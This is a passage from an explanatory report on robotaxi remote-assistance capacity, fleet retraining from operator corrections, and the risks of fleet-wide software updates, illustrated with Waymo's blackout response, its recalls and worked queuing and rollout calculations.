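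Batches also take away much of the advantage of a large operator pool. If the fleet and its staff both grow tenfold, to 10,000 cars and 200 operators, fewer than 1 percent of independent requests have to wait. But if a shared problem stops the same proportion of the larger fleet, the batch contains 500 cars and the average wait is still 48 seconds. Daw and colleagues prove more generally that when batches and staff grow together, the workload per operator still jumps when a batch arrives and then falls as operators work through it, and growth does not smooth out these jumps.

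They also calculate, from public data on driving and on how often test cars needed help, that remote support takes far fewer people than putting a safety driver in each car. That is probably still true with an occasional blackout. But their method is hard to use for emergencies because it limits overload only as an average over time. A limit of 1 percent permits about 88 hours of overload a year, so a company that has a one-hour surge each year could comfortably meet its target without planning for blackouts. It would do better to set a second target for the surge, such as the longest acceptable wait when half of a city's traffic lights are out.

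### Ways to limit a surge

In the example, halving the number of requests, halving the time each one takes or doubling the number of operators would each reduce the number of stopped cars from 760 to 520, which is still more than half the fleet. Combining any two of these measures would bring the operators' capacity roughly level with demand.

Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it updated its cars to give them more information about power cuts. Staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars in it need fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. Waymo gives no figure for the reduction, but the example fleet would have to eliminate about three-quarters of its requests to keep the queue from growing.

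Removing a confirmation step lets through any mistakes it was catching. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car following the four-way-stop rule there could have driven out at the wrong time. It would be safer to drop the confirmation only when the software can see that nobody is directing traffic and that other drivers are taking turns. A long queue does justify asking less often, because each waiting car then blocks a lane for half an hour instead of a few seconds. When a crossing is risky, though, the better alternative is for the car to turn onto another road before the junction or park.

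Group answers keep a person involved with much less work for operators. If the blackout affects 100 junctions and operators check each one every ten minutes, they give ten answers a minute, however many cars pass through, instead of handling 83 requests a minute from individual cars. The operator could confirm that the signal is dark and that no officer is present, and each car would still decide when it was its turn to go.

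A wrong group answer reaches every car in the group. If operators are wrong one time in a hundred, separate answers spread the mistakes across the city, but one wrong group answer could send 20 cars in a row past the same police officer. A second operator could check each group answer with little extra work, since the control room can just handle 20 answers a minute, though that would leave no time for anything else. Group answers should also expire quickly, because an officer may arrive a minute after the check.

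Reserve staff are useful only if they can start quickly. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Reuters in an analysis carried by Cyprus Mail that regulators should make sure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. The example fleet would need at least 77 operators to keep up with five requests an hour from each car. Keeping the 57 extra people on duty around the clock for a year at $30 an hour would cost about $15 million, or $15,000 per car. Staff who need half an hour to reach a desk would be much cheaper, but about 700 cars would have stopped by the time they arrived.

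Reserve operators speed up the recovery even if they arrive late. If 20 more operators joined when the power came back, the control room would clear the queue of 760 cars in about 24 minutes instead of almost an hour and a half. A company could also train people who already work in the building, such as those who review recorded trips, to answer requests in an emergency. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives said the company can increase its remote staff when demand rises and had improved its staffing for major incidents, but they gave no numbers.

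Companies need separate reserve staff for first responders, because those calls go to the hotline. A California law gave companies until July 2026 to start answering such calls within 30 seconds. San Francisco had trouble with Waymo's hotline even before the blackout. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes to the hotline on one afternoon in June 2025, and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

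Withdrawing cars can prevent much of the backlog, but only in the first few minutes. If the company waits ten minutes before telling every moving car to park, and the cars can park without help, the operators need about 22 minutes to deal with the 430 that have already stopped. If it waits half an hour, they need 35 minutes. Waiting longer adds little to the queue, because nearly all the cars that are going to stop have already done so.

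Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the hearing that the company did not cancel trips immediately because it wanted to get riders to their destinations. The utility's estimates of when the power would return were also too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the company responded well once the city told it about the problems but should have been more proactive, according to KTVU's *San Francisco mayor asked Waymo to remove robotaxis during outage*.

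Waymo had detected some dark traffic signals by noon, five hours before the surge. Suspending all service then would have stranded riders over a problem its cars were still handling. A more moderate response would be to finish existing trips but accept no new ones into the dark area, so that the number of cars there falls before the queue grows. A false alarm would then cost the company some fares. The cars also need somewhere to go, and Waymo could not rely on its depots. Some of its facilities had lost power, which is why it had started bringing cars back at about 3 p.m.

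Of these remedies, only parking without a connection works when operators cannot reach the cars. Zhu told Wang that cars in such a failure should ideally pull over instead of stopping in a traffic lane. A car could store an up-to-date list of safe stopping places and drive to the nearest one when it loses contact. On an elevated road with no shoulder, it would have to continue to the next exit. Continuing is reasonable if only the connection has failed, but not if the fault affects the cameras or the driving software.

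Hundreds of cars looking for a space at the same time could cause another jam, as the cars at the fireworks did. At six metres each, 400 cars need 2.4 kilometres of free kerb. The company would therefore have to assign the cars to different places while it can still communicate with them.

An earthquake would be a much harder test than a power cut, because it could damage roads and disable the mobile network and traffic lights at the same time. Koopman called the San Francisco blackout "a shot across the bow" for that reason. The city has asked state regulators to require companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to rehearse them with local agencies. A useful rehearsal would be to cut the connection to some cars without warning the control room and count how many get out of traffic by themselves.

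## Using operators' corrections to retrain the whole fleet

Retraining aims to reduce how much help robots need, whereas reserve staff, group answers and early parking limit the damage when robots need more help than operators can give. When an operator guides one taxi past a closed lane, the company gains an example of what any of its taxis should do there. Because the whole fleet runs the same policy, one round of training can apply the correction to every car.

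### From an intervention to a new policy

Hoque and colleagues reduce the process to two steps. The software first adds each new situation and the operator's action in it to a shared dataset. It then trains the policy on that dataset to match the operators' actions as closely as possible. Every robot runs the updated policy. In their model the policy can change at every time step, whereas a company would normally test a new version before releasing it.

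The dataset leaves out hard resets. A worker who picks up a fallen delivery robot gets it moving again but does not demonstrate how to stay upright, so the most expensive interventions provide the least training data. Remote driving provides the most, because it records an action at every moment. Advice provides less, because an answer such as "the left lane is closed" labels only one scene, and a suggested path shows where the car should go but not how to steer.

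Companies say little about how they use operators' corrections. Motional told Senator Markey in a letter that plans a person has reviewed can become "high-confidence training data" and spread what one car learns across the fleet. Interiano writes that Aurora uses recorded sessions to improve its product but doesn't say whether it trains its software on them. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations for training its operators.

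### Why recorded demonstrations are not enough

A company could instead record skilled drivers for thousands of hours and train the policy to copy them. But skilled drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings would contain few examples of steering back from it.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how many mistakes this can cause. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in situations like those in the recordings, and a task takes T steps. If mistakes didn't affect which situations the robot met next, the policy would make Tε of them on average. But one mistake can put the robot in a situation unlike any in the recordings, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes can then grow with T²ε.

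A policy with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step task if it always recovers, and about 5 if it never does. In a 200-step task, the averages are 0.2 and about 19, so doubling the task's length roughly quadruples the mistakes if the policy never recovers.

Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, the method that EnsembleDAgger builds on, deals with this by letting the learner make its own mistakes. After a first round on the expert's recordings, the policy controls the robot and retrains on the expert's answers to the situations it reaches, together with all the earlier data. After enough rounds, the data covers the situations that the policy itself gets into. The extra cost compared with the expert is then at most about

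u × T × ε,

where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a taxi drifts towards the kerb, an expert can correct it within a few steps and u is small. If it drives into a canal, no correction helps. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for simple copying.

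Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A policy trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the kart never fell off. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed what to do right beside one. Policies that trained on their own mistakes eventually learned to get free.

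A fleet benefits less from the method than these experiments suggest. The DAgger expert labels every situation the learner reaches, but an operator usually sees only those where a robot requested help. A car that fails without sending a request adds nothing to the dataset, so retraining on interventions will not fix these silent failures unless somebody finds them another way.

### Operators who disagree

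One operator may always pass a parked van on the left and another on the right. Both are correct, but a policy trained to output a single action may learn the average of the two and steer straight at the van.

*IIFL* (implicit interactive fleet learning) reproduces this problem in a simulated maze. The robot learned from 100 demonstrations, each passing above or below an obstacle at random. An ordinary copying policy averaged the upward and downward movements to zero and never got past the fork in 100 trials.

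The proposed solution is a network that scores actions instead of choosing one. It assigns an energy E(s, a) to each action a in situation s, and the energy is low for actions that operators tend to take. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(−E(s, a)). At the fork, both routes have low energy and the space between them has high energy, so the robot picks one route and follows it.

Disagreement between operators also confuses the software that decides when to ask for help. Networks that each prefer a different good route look uncertain, even though either route would work. IIFL trains two energy networks and compares their full range of preferences:

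D = average of (E₂ − E₁) over actions drawn from network 1 + average of (E₁ − E₂) over actions drawn from network 2.

If both networks rate left and right equally, D is zero and does not prompt the robot to request help. If they have learned different preferences, as tends to happen in unfamiliar places, D is large.

The researchers then used four real robot arms, which had to push a cube around a central obstacle. When both routes were the same length, one of the two operators always went clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The table gives averages from three runs of each method.

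| Kind of policy | Successes without corrections | Successes with corrections | Hard resets without corrections | Hard resets with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs one action | 2.0 | 7.0 | 51.0 | 47.3 |
| Scores actions by energy | 20.3 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.0 |

Corrections helped both kinds of policy finish more tasks, but the policy that averaged the corrections lost much of their benefit. The corrections hardly changed the number of collisions that needed a reset, possibly because the runs lasted only 150 time steps.

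The energy method is slow. On the researchers' hardware, it took about half a second longer to choose an action, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels more than 6 metres in that time. The method also assumes that every operator acts well or nearly well, so it can handle operators choosing different good routes but not an operator choosing a bad one. A company could reduce disagreement more easily by setting a rule, such as always passing on the left if there is room, although no set of rules covers every street and operators may not follow them.

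### Learning many tasks at once

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that uses operators' interventions to train both the robots' policy and the software that asks for help. That software predicts the next few moments from recent camera images and requests help if they resemble past failures or look unlike anything in its data. It labels the moments just before an intervention as failures, a rule also used in earlier work on the original Sirius system. One drawback is that an operator who steps in too soon teaches the robots to ask for help too often.

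Liu and colleagues tested the system on 12 simulated household tasks and 10 tasks with a real arm. The policy began with 50 demonstrations per task and went through three rounds of 100 runs per task. People watched every run in the first round, because the software had no failures to learn from yet, and afterwards watched only when it alerted them. Success without help rose by 13 percent in simulation and 45 percent on the real arm. With help available, the robots succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. These are good results, but they come from five operators and slow tasks in which a person can easily correct a mistake. Liu and colleagues say the system could be harder to use for fast-moving tasks.

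Robot foundation models can also learn from corrections. The robotics company Physical Intelligence built one that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe. The model starts from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many kinds of robot. For each new task, training then repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure and may take over to correct a mistake.
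2. A second network learns from all the attempts to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done.
3. The software uses these estimates to mark which actions helped. The policy trains on good and bad actions alike, with the mark as an extra input, so that the robot can later ask it for the good kind.

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has an estimated 200 steps to go. If the estimate falls to 120 after 50 steps, it has dropped by 80, so the advantage is 80 − 50 = 30. If a sleeve slips and the estimate instead rises to 210 over those 50 steps, the advantage is −60. The policy can therefore learn from the robot's unaided attempts as well as from corrections, including attempts that went wrong without anyone stepping in.

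On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues also report that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These results are for the whole method, so they do not isolate the gain from people's corrections.

If a robot's failure rate halves but its speed doubles, operators have as much work as before. A robot that attempts 30 boxes an hour and fails at 10 percent of them has three failures an hour. If it attempts 60 and fails at 5 percent, it still has three. The company gets twice as many boxes for the same amount of help, but it cannot give each operator more robots.

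### What Motional's figures show

The clearest published example from a working fleet is Motional's, where stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of remote interactions to about 6 percent. Because these figures are shares, they do not show how often the cars needed help.

Suppose Motional's cars made 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 for stationary obstacles and 10 for everything else. If the other requests stayed at 10, a 6 percent share for obstacles means the total fell to about 11, a drop of nearly 90 percent. But if the cars moved to busier streets and the other requests rose to 94, the total would still be 100. Both cases are consistent with the letter. The only certain change is in the ratio of obstacle requests to other requests, which went from nine to one to about one to sixteen.

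The figures are also weak evidence for learning from corrections in particular. Motional says that remote interactions helped it find things to improve, but its engineers may have read the records and rewritten the software by hand rather than training it on operators' answers.

### How a mistaken correction spreads

An operator's mistake normally affects one robot, but it can affect the whole fleet if it enters the training data. In Austin, a Waymo agent wrongly answered that a school bus's signals were not active. If a company trained its software on an answer like that, its other cars could learn to misread similar buses.

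The retrained cars might also stop asking for help in these situations. A car with several networks asks for help when the networks disagree. Training them all on the same wrong answer makes them agree, so although the first car stopped and asked about the bus, the next may drive past it without alerting anyone.

An operator's mistake does the most harm in rare scenes, where corrections are also most useful. If the data contains only three school buses seen from an odd angle, one wrong answer is a third of the evidence. Common scenes are fairly safe because correct answers far outnumber mistakes, as when a thousand operators have answered questions about cones and ten were wrong.

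Some training methods give corrections extra weight. If a dataset has 100,000 ordinary moments and 1,000 corrections, and the software draws half its training examples from each group, each correction counts as much as 100 ordinary moments.

Careless approvals do similar damage. If an operator approves all 200 plans in a shift without checking them and two are bad, both enter the dataset as human-reviewed. The policy then trains on its own mistakes as if they were correct.

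A second person could check corrections before training, since no car is waiting for an answer by then. Checking everything would be expensive, because the example fleet of 1,000 cars produces 400 hours of sessions a day. Checking only rare scenes, answers that affect safety, and cases where the car rejected the advice or the trip later went wrong would make more sense. The company should also record which sessions it used to train each policy, so that it can remove a bad answer and retrain the policies that used it.

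### Fewer and harder requests

Retraining usually eliminates the easy requests first, because they are common and operators answer them consistently. The remaining requests are harder and take operators longer to answer.

In the earlier example, nine requests in ten take 30 seconds and the tenth takes five and a half minutes. If retraining eliminates all the short requests, the fleet of 1,000 cars makes 100 requests an hour instead of 1,000. The company still needs 14 operators, down from 24, if they are to be busy less than 70 percent of the time. Even with 14 operators, the average wait rises from half a second to about 7 seconds, because a car that finds every operator busy has to wait for a long session to end.

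Each operator now handles about seven requests an hour instead of 42, and all seven are difficult. New operators no longer get simple cases to practise on, and experienced ones may lose skill during the longer gaps between requests. Recorded sessions can replace some of that practice, but a company has to schedule them.

The quality of the training data may also fall, which could slow progress. Operators are more likely to disagree about a hard scene or get it wrong, and each type of hard scene appears less often, so there are fewer correct answers to outweigh a wrong one.

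### Needing less help or asking less often

Robots may request help less often because their policy has improved or because their threshold for requesting help has risen. These causes can be hard to separate in Sirius-Fleet, which raises its threshold for calling a scene unfamiliar as people intervene less in a task, on the assumption that fewer interventions mean a better policy. If the threshold moved from flagging the strangest 20 percent of scenes to the strangest 5 percent, requests triggered by unfamiliar scenes would fall by three-quarters even if the policy had learned nothing. People would then have fewer chances to intervene, which could raise the threshold again.

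Liu and colleagues also tested the policy with the monitoring switched off, and it still improved, which is good evidence that the gains did not depend on operators' help. A robotaxi company cannot run the same test on public roads, because it cannot switch off help there. It may also reduce requests for help on purpose, as Waymo did when it cut the number of confirmations its cars needed after the San Francisco blackout.

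The earlier example of 10,000 task runs shows how misleading the number of requests can be. At first, 0.5 percent of runs fail, and the detector catches 95 percent of failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of good runs. In one scenario, retraining halves the failures and the detector stays the same. In the other, the policy stays the same, but the detector's threshold is raised, so it catches only 60 percent of failures and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of good runs.

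| Fleet | Failures | Requests | Failures without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 246 | 2.5 |
| Policy improves | 25 | 223 | 1.3 |
| Robots ask less | 50 | 80 | 20 |

The fleet that improved makes only 9 percent fewer requests because most of its requests were, and still are, false alarms. The fleet that just requests help less readily makes 67 percent fewer and has eight times as many silent failures. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially, but without a figure for silent failures, we can't tell whether its vehicles improved or just request help less readily.

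Reviewers can tell the two apart by checking runs at random. If 20 runs in 10,000 failed silently, reviewers who checked 1,500 unflagged runs would have a 5 percent chance of finding no failures. Checking 1 percent of trips in the fleet of 1,000 cars would cover 200 recordings a day, so reviewing 1,500 would take about eight days.

A company could also replay scenes from a year earlier in which its cars asked for help, and see what the new policy would do. The policy has learned something if it proceeds without asking and its plan agrees with answers that a second person has checked, but if the plan is wrong, it has only become more confident. The company must have kept these scenes out of the training data, since otherwise the policy may have memorised them.

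Requests per mile also depend on where the cars drive and on the rules for when they ask for help. A fleet that expands into quiet suburbs will make fewer requests per mile even if its software hasn't changed, so the company should compare the same streets at the same times of day and report any change in those rules. Field-crew retrievals and blocked lanes per mile are also useful evidence, because a stuck car blocks the street whether or not its software sends a request.

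## When a shared software or model update goes wrong

When a company installs a retrained policy on every robot, every robot gets the policy's faults as well as its improvements. The average failure rate may hardly change, but many more robots can fail at once.

If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance of failing in any given hour, and the failures are independent, about 10 robots fail in an hour, give or take 3. The chance that more than 25 fail in the same hour is less than 1 in 50,000. If a single shared defect causes all the failures instead, and strikes every robot at once in 1 percent of hours, the average is still 10 an hour, but on average 99 hours out of 100 have no failures and the other has 1,000. Twenty operators who each need a minute per robot can handle 10 failures immediately, but they need 50 minutes to handle 1,000, and the average robot waits almost 25 minutes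 for help.

The second fleet can also look safer for a while. It has a 50% chance of running for 69 hours without a failure, whereas the first fleet has failures almost every hour.

### The beta-factor model

Most fleets fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers describe such cases with the beta-factor model, which they have long used to judge how much protection backup equipment gives in places such as nuclear power stations. The model assumes that a share β of a unit's failures have a cause that disables every unit at once. If the chance that a unit fails is p, the chance of a shared failure is βp and the chance that the unit fails by itself is (1 − β)p.

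For two backup pumps, the chance that both fail is approximately

((1 − β)p)² + βp.

If each pump fails 1 percent of the time and β is zero, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If β is 10 percent, both fail about 1 time in 925. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a third pump of the same kind would barely reduce it.

In the fleet of 1,000 robots, a β of 5 percent means that between nine and ten robots fail in an ordinary hour. In one hour out of 2,000, or about four times a year, all 1,000 fail. If retraining halves the independent failures but doesn't change the shared ones, operators have half as much everyday work, but there are still about four mass failures a year. If the company then cut its operators from 20 to 10, they would need 100 minutes to clear each mass failure.

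The model is harder to apply to robots than to pumps, because pump operators can estimate β from decades of records and a robot company with a new policy has almost none. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, but a software defect present in every car may cause failures only under certain conditions. More detailed models let a shared cause disable each unit with some probability. For example, if a badly marked road closure triggers the defect and is on the routes of 3 percent of the cars, about 30 cars in a fleet of 1,000 are affected.

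The trigger therefore matters as much as the defect. A fault in how the software handles dates could stop every car at midnight, while one involving school buses causes scattered failures on weekday mornings and afternoons, which an operator could easily take for unrelated mistakes.

### How one release sent cars past school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall is the clearest documented case of an update giving a whole fleet the same fault. American companies have to file a recall when they find a safety defect, even if a software download can fix it. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect.

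The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

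The older feature had not caused this problem before the predictions changed. Engineers could easily have missed the problem if they tested the feature alone or checked only whether the new predictions were more accurate on average.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on September 22. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. A safety committee approved a hotfix (an urgent update outside the normal schedule) on October 30, and it reached the last car on November 17, about two months after the broad deployment of the faulty release. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

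These failures were rare per mile driven. Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week that summer, according to an NHTSA report quoted in School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. The citations fell within about seven weeks, so there was roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. The true rate of violations was higher, because some, including the first known case, brought no citation. NHTSA had inferred from one incident and the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before, which is sensible when every car runs the same software.

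Waymo does not say in the filing whether the new prediction method was a learned model or ordinary code. The school-bus recall is the closest example, but nobody appears to have publicly traced a simultaneous, fleet-wide robot failure to a newly trained model. Baidu has not explained the Wuhan stoppage, and the cars in the San Francisco blackout were following an existing precaution.

The hotfix did not end the violations. According to the NTSB, the Austin case in which a remote agent gave the wrong answer happened about two months later, and another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route, followed within two days. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate for 2,895 vehicles, since most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no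 citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it.

### Defects that whole fleets shared

In an earlier example, from October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, which is sensible after most minor collisions, but it dragged her about 20 feet. All of Cruise's driverless cars could have made the same mistake, and the company recalled 950 of them the next month. It estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

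Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. It describes the first two in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the two from November. Their vehicle count comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a mocking article on a car-news site, and is less certain than the other counts.

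| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive on while a school bus was still signalling | Update, November 5–17, 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development at filing |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Drive at speed into a freeway construction zone | Freeway restrictions, then an update, June 16–29, 2026 |
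| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep going | Freeway driving halted; update in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Respond wrongly to a person directing traffic | Update completed November 6, 2026 |

The flooding and construction recalls cover software going back to March 2022, and Waymo does not blame either problem on a particular release. Both look more like weaknesses that the fleet had shared for years and that went unnoticed until enough cars met the conditions that trigger them. A company can undo a bad update by returning to an earlier version, but with a weakness of this kind, every earlier version may have it too.

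The construction cases also show how a shared trigger produces a cluster of errors. On April 19, 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. If such events were independent and happened once every ten days on average, the chance of seven on a given day would be less than 1 in 50 billion. More likely, the same or similar closures lay on several cars' routes, and each car's software made the same mistake.

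Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events, introduced measures to improve how its cars handled closures, and restricted freeway driving again after the May events. It updated the software in June. These two rounds of corrections did not solve the problem. In November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in those incidents, but California then barred the company from its freeways.

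### Why operators may not notice

If a robot relies on its policy's own signals to detect failures, a faulty update may cause it to fail without requesting help. Detectors that use the policy's internal values, such as those in *SAFE* and *VLA-FAIL*, need new thresholds after an update, because thresholds set using the old version's successful runs no longer guarantee the same false-alarm rate.

An independent detector might not have helped with the school buses either. The cars recognised the bus, stopped for it and then moved for a reason the software treated as good, and none of those steps would necessarily look unfamiliar. A simple separate rule, such as "never pass a bus with its stop arm out", would have blocked the movement whatever the policy had calculated, as long as the car recognised the stop arm.

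Waymo's remedy for the construction zones included letting remote assistance do more once a car had entered one. CBS News interviewed Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car sped up as it drove through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit. An operator who joins at that point has very little time to understand the scene.

Operators used to the old version may not notice a change in the cars' proposed plans. Suppose an update lowers the share of good plans from 99 in 100 to 97. The number of bad plans triples, but a single operator handling 42 requests an hour goes from seeing one every two or three hours to seeing about one an hour, which is too few to be sure that anything has changed.

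Pooling the records makes the change much easier to see. A thousand requests would contain about 10 bad plans with the old version and 30 with the new one, a much larger difference than chance would explain. The control room should therefore record the software version with each request and compare versions every day, using answers that a reviewer has checked. It should also tell operators what an update changes and ask them to be slower to approve plans for the first few days.

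If an update causes many cars to need help in the same hour, there may be too few operators to respond, even if they are all alert. Because the company chooses the release date, it would make sense to schedule extra staff for each release, which is far cheaper than keeping them all year.

### Tests and silent running

The first safeguard is regression testing, in which engineers run the new version through scenes that the old version handled correctly. The scenes should also include every past failure the company has fixed. To catch the school-bus fault, the test would have to run the prediction and planning software together. It would also have to continue until the bus had folded in its stop arm, because a test that ended when the car stopped would count the run as a success.

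Even large sets of test scenes can miss occasional failures. If the new version goes wrong in 1 percent of school-bus scenes and the set contains 200 varied ones, it has a 13 percent chance of passing them all. In replayed recordings, the other vehicles repeat their original movements however the new version drives, so engineers also need a simulation in which other road users react.

Next, the company can run the new version in the background on cars that the old version is driving. Both versions receive the same sensor data, and the software records where their plans differ for engineers to examine. Because the new version doesn't control the car, it puts nobody at risk, so the whole fleet can take part if its computers have enough spare capacity.

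Judging by the citation rate, silent running on a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would encounter a fault like the school-bus one about three times a week. Each case would appear as a disagreement in which the old version waits and the new one would go. These cases would be hard to find, because if the two versions differ noticeably once every 100 miles, the fleet records 40,000 disagreements a week, and many of them will be improvements. Sorting the disagreements by scene would help, since the list for stopped school buses should be short enough for a person to read in full.

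Silent running cannot show what happens after the new version makes its first mistake. The old version is still driving, so the car never reaches the unfamiliar situations that Ross and colleagues identified as the reason small mistakes grow into large ones. Testing how the new version handles those situations eventually requires letting it drive.

### What a small rollout can rule out

In a staged rollout, a company gives the new version to a few robots and widens the release if the results are good. This limits the damage from common faults. But a week without trouble is much weaker evidence against rare faults than it might seem.

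Suppose 30 cars run the new version for a week, and each drives 100 miles a day without a failure. That makes 21,000 miles. If failures occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

A test of 21,000 miles without a failure rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 7,000 miles. Waymo drives over 4 million miles a week, so a version that passed this test could still cause about 570 failures a week across the fleet.

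Thirty cars, or 1 percent of a fleet of 3,000, would cover 40,000 miles in a week at the fleet's average of about 190 miles a day per car. The table shows how the limit falls as more of the fleet takes part.

| Share of fleet, one week without a failure | Miles driven | Weekly failures still plausible across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40,000 | 300 |
| 5% | 200,000 | 60 |
| 20% | 800,000 | 15 |
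| 100% | 4,000,000 | 3 |

A fault that appears once every million miles, slightly more often than the school-bus citations, would probably get through a careful rollout schedule. If the company spends a week each at 1, 5 and 20 percent of the fleet, the cars cover 1.04 million miles, and there is a 35 percent chance that the fault never appears. Once the whole fleet has the update, it appears about four times a week. Waymo's August release had been out for several weeks before its broad deployment, and the first known school-bus case came after that deployment. Waymo does not say how many cars were using the release during those weeks.

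The method is impractical by itself for the most serious crashes. Ruling out a rate of one in 100 million miles, the rarer end of Cruise's estimate, takes 300 million miles without a failure. Waymo's entire fleet would need about 75 weeks to drive that far, and the company would want to release many newer versions in that time.

Frequent events are much more useful. If cars average 15 miles an hour and make one help request an hour, the 21,000-mile trial produces about 1,400 requests, give or take 37. A 10 percent rise would add 140 and stand out, although it would be harder to detect if many requests came from the same obstacle. Hard braking, retrievals and rejected advice can also give early warning. The fairest comparison is with cars running the old version on the same streets at the same hours, because a rainy week or a marathon affects both groups.

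The miles also have to include the right situations. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles. The trial would then include about four encounters, and handling all four correctly would rule out only failure rates above 53 percent. A trial during the July school holidays might include none. Location matters too. Waymo's service had been spreading to 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and a week without problems in Phoenix would be little evidence of how the cars handle snow or unfamiliar road markings elsewhere. Before widening a release, a company should require a minimum number of encounters with school buses, roadworks and emergency vehicles, and use simulation or a closed course where it cannot reach that minimum on the road.

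### Going back to the old version

If the trial goes badly, the company can roll the robots back to the previous version. This works best when each robot stores a copy of that version. A parked car can then switch without a large download, and could do so by itself if the new version failed its startup checks. A moving car should normally park first, because changing its driving software in traffic would add another risk.

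After a rollback, the old version also has to work with whatever has changed since its release. If the company has changed its map format or the messages that operators send, a car that goes back to last month's software may be unable to read the new maps or messages. Engineers therefore need to test the rollback as well as the update. They also have to keep the detector's old thresholds, because those were set for the old policy.

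Waymo chose to correct the school-bus fault with a new update, which let it keep the release's other changes. The hotfix took 12 days to reach every car, and the last of the 12 citations came on November 14, three days before the rollout finished. A gradual rollout limits the harm if the fix itself is faulty, but it leaves cars with the original fault on the road for longer. The case for a fast rollout is stronger when the fault is more dangerous and better understood.

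Restricting where the robots go is usually quicker than either remedy. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40-mile-per-hour road and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, the company applied weather limits and map changes to all affected cars. These limits depend on somebody predicting where the trouble will be. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

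School buses are easier to predict. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure the cars would obey the law. The limit would have reduced rides at busy times, and it would not have covered buses stopping on streets far from any school. But it would have reduced the danger from both causes of the violations, the faulty predictions and the agent's wrong answer.

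### Keeping two versions in service

A company can also run different software on different parts of its fleet, so that one defect is less likely to affect every robot. Suppose each version has a 2 percent chance per year of a defect that stops all the cars using it. With one version, the whole fleet has a 2 percent chance of stopping each year. If the fleet is split evenly between two versions whose defects are independent, the chance that both have such a defect in the same year is 0.04 percent, and even then the two halves would probably not stop on the same day. But the chance that half the fleet stops rises to about 4 percent.

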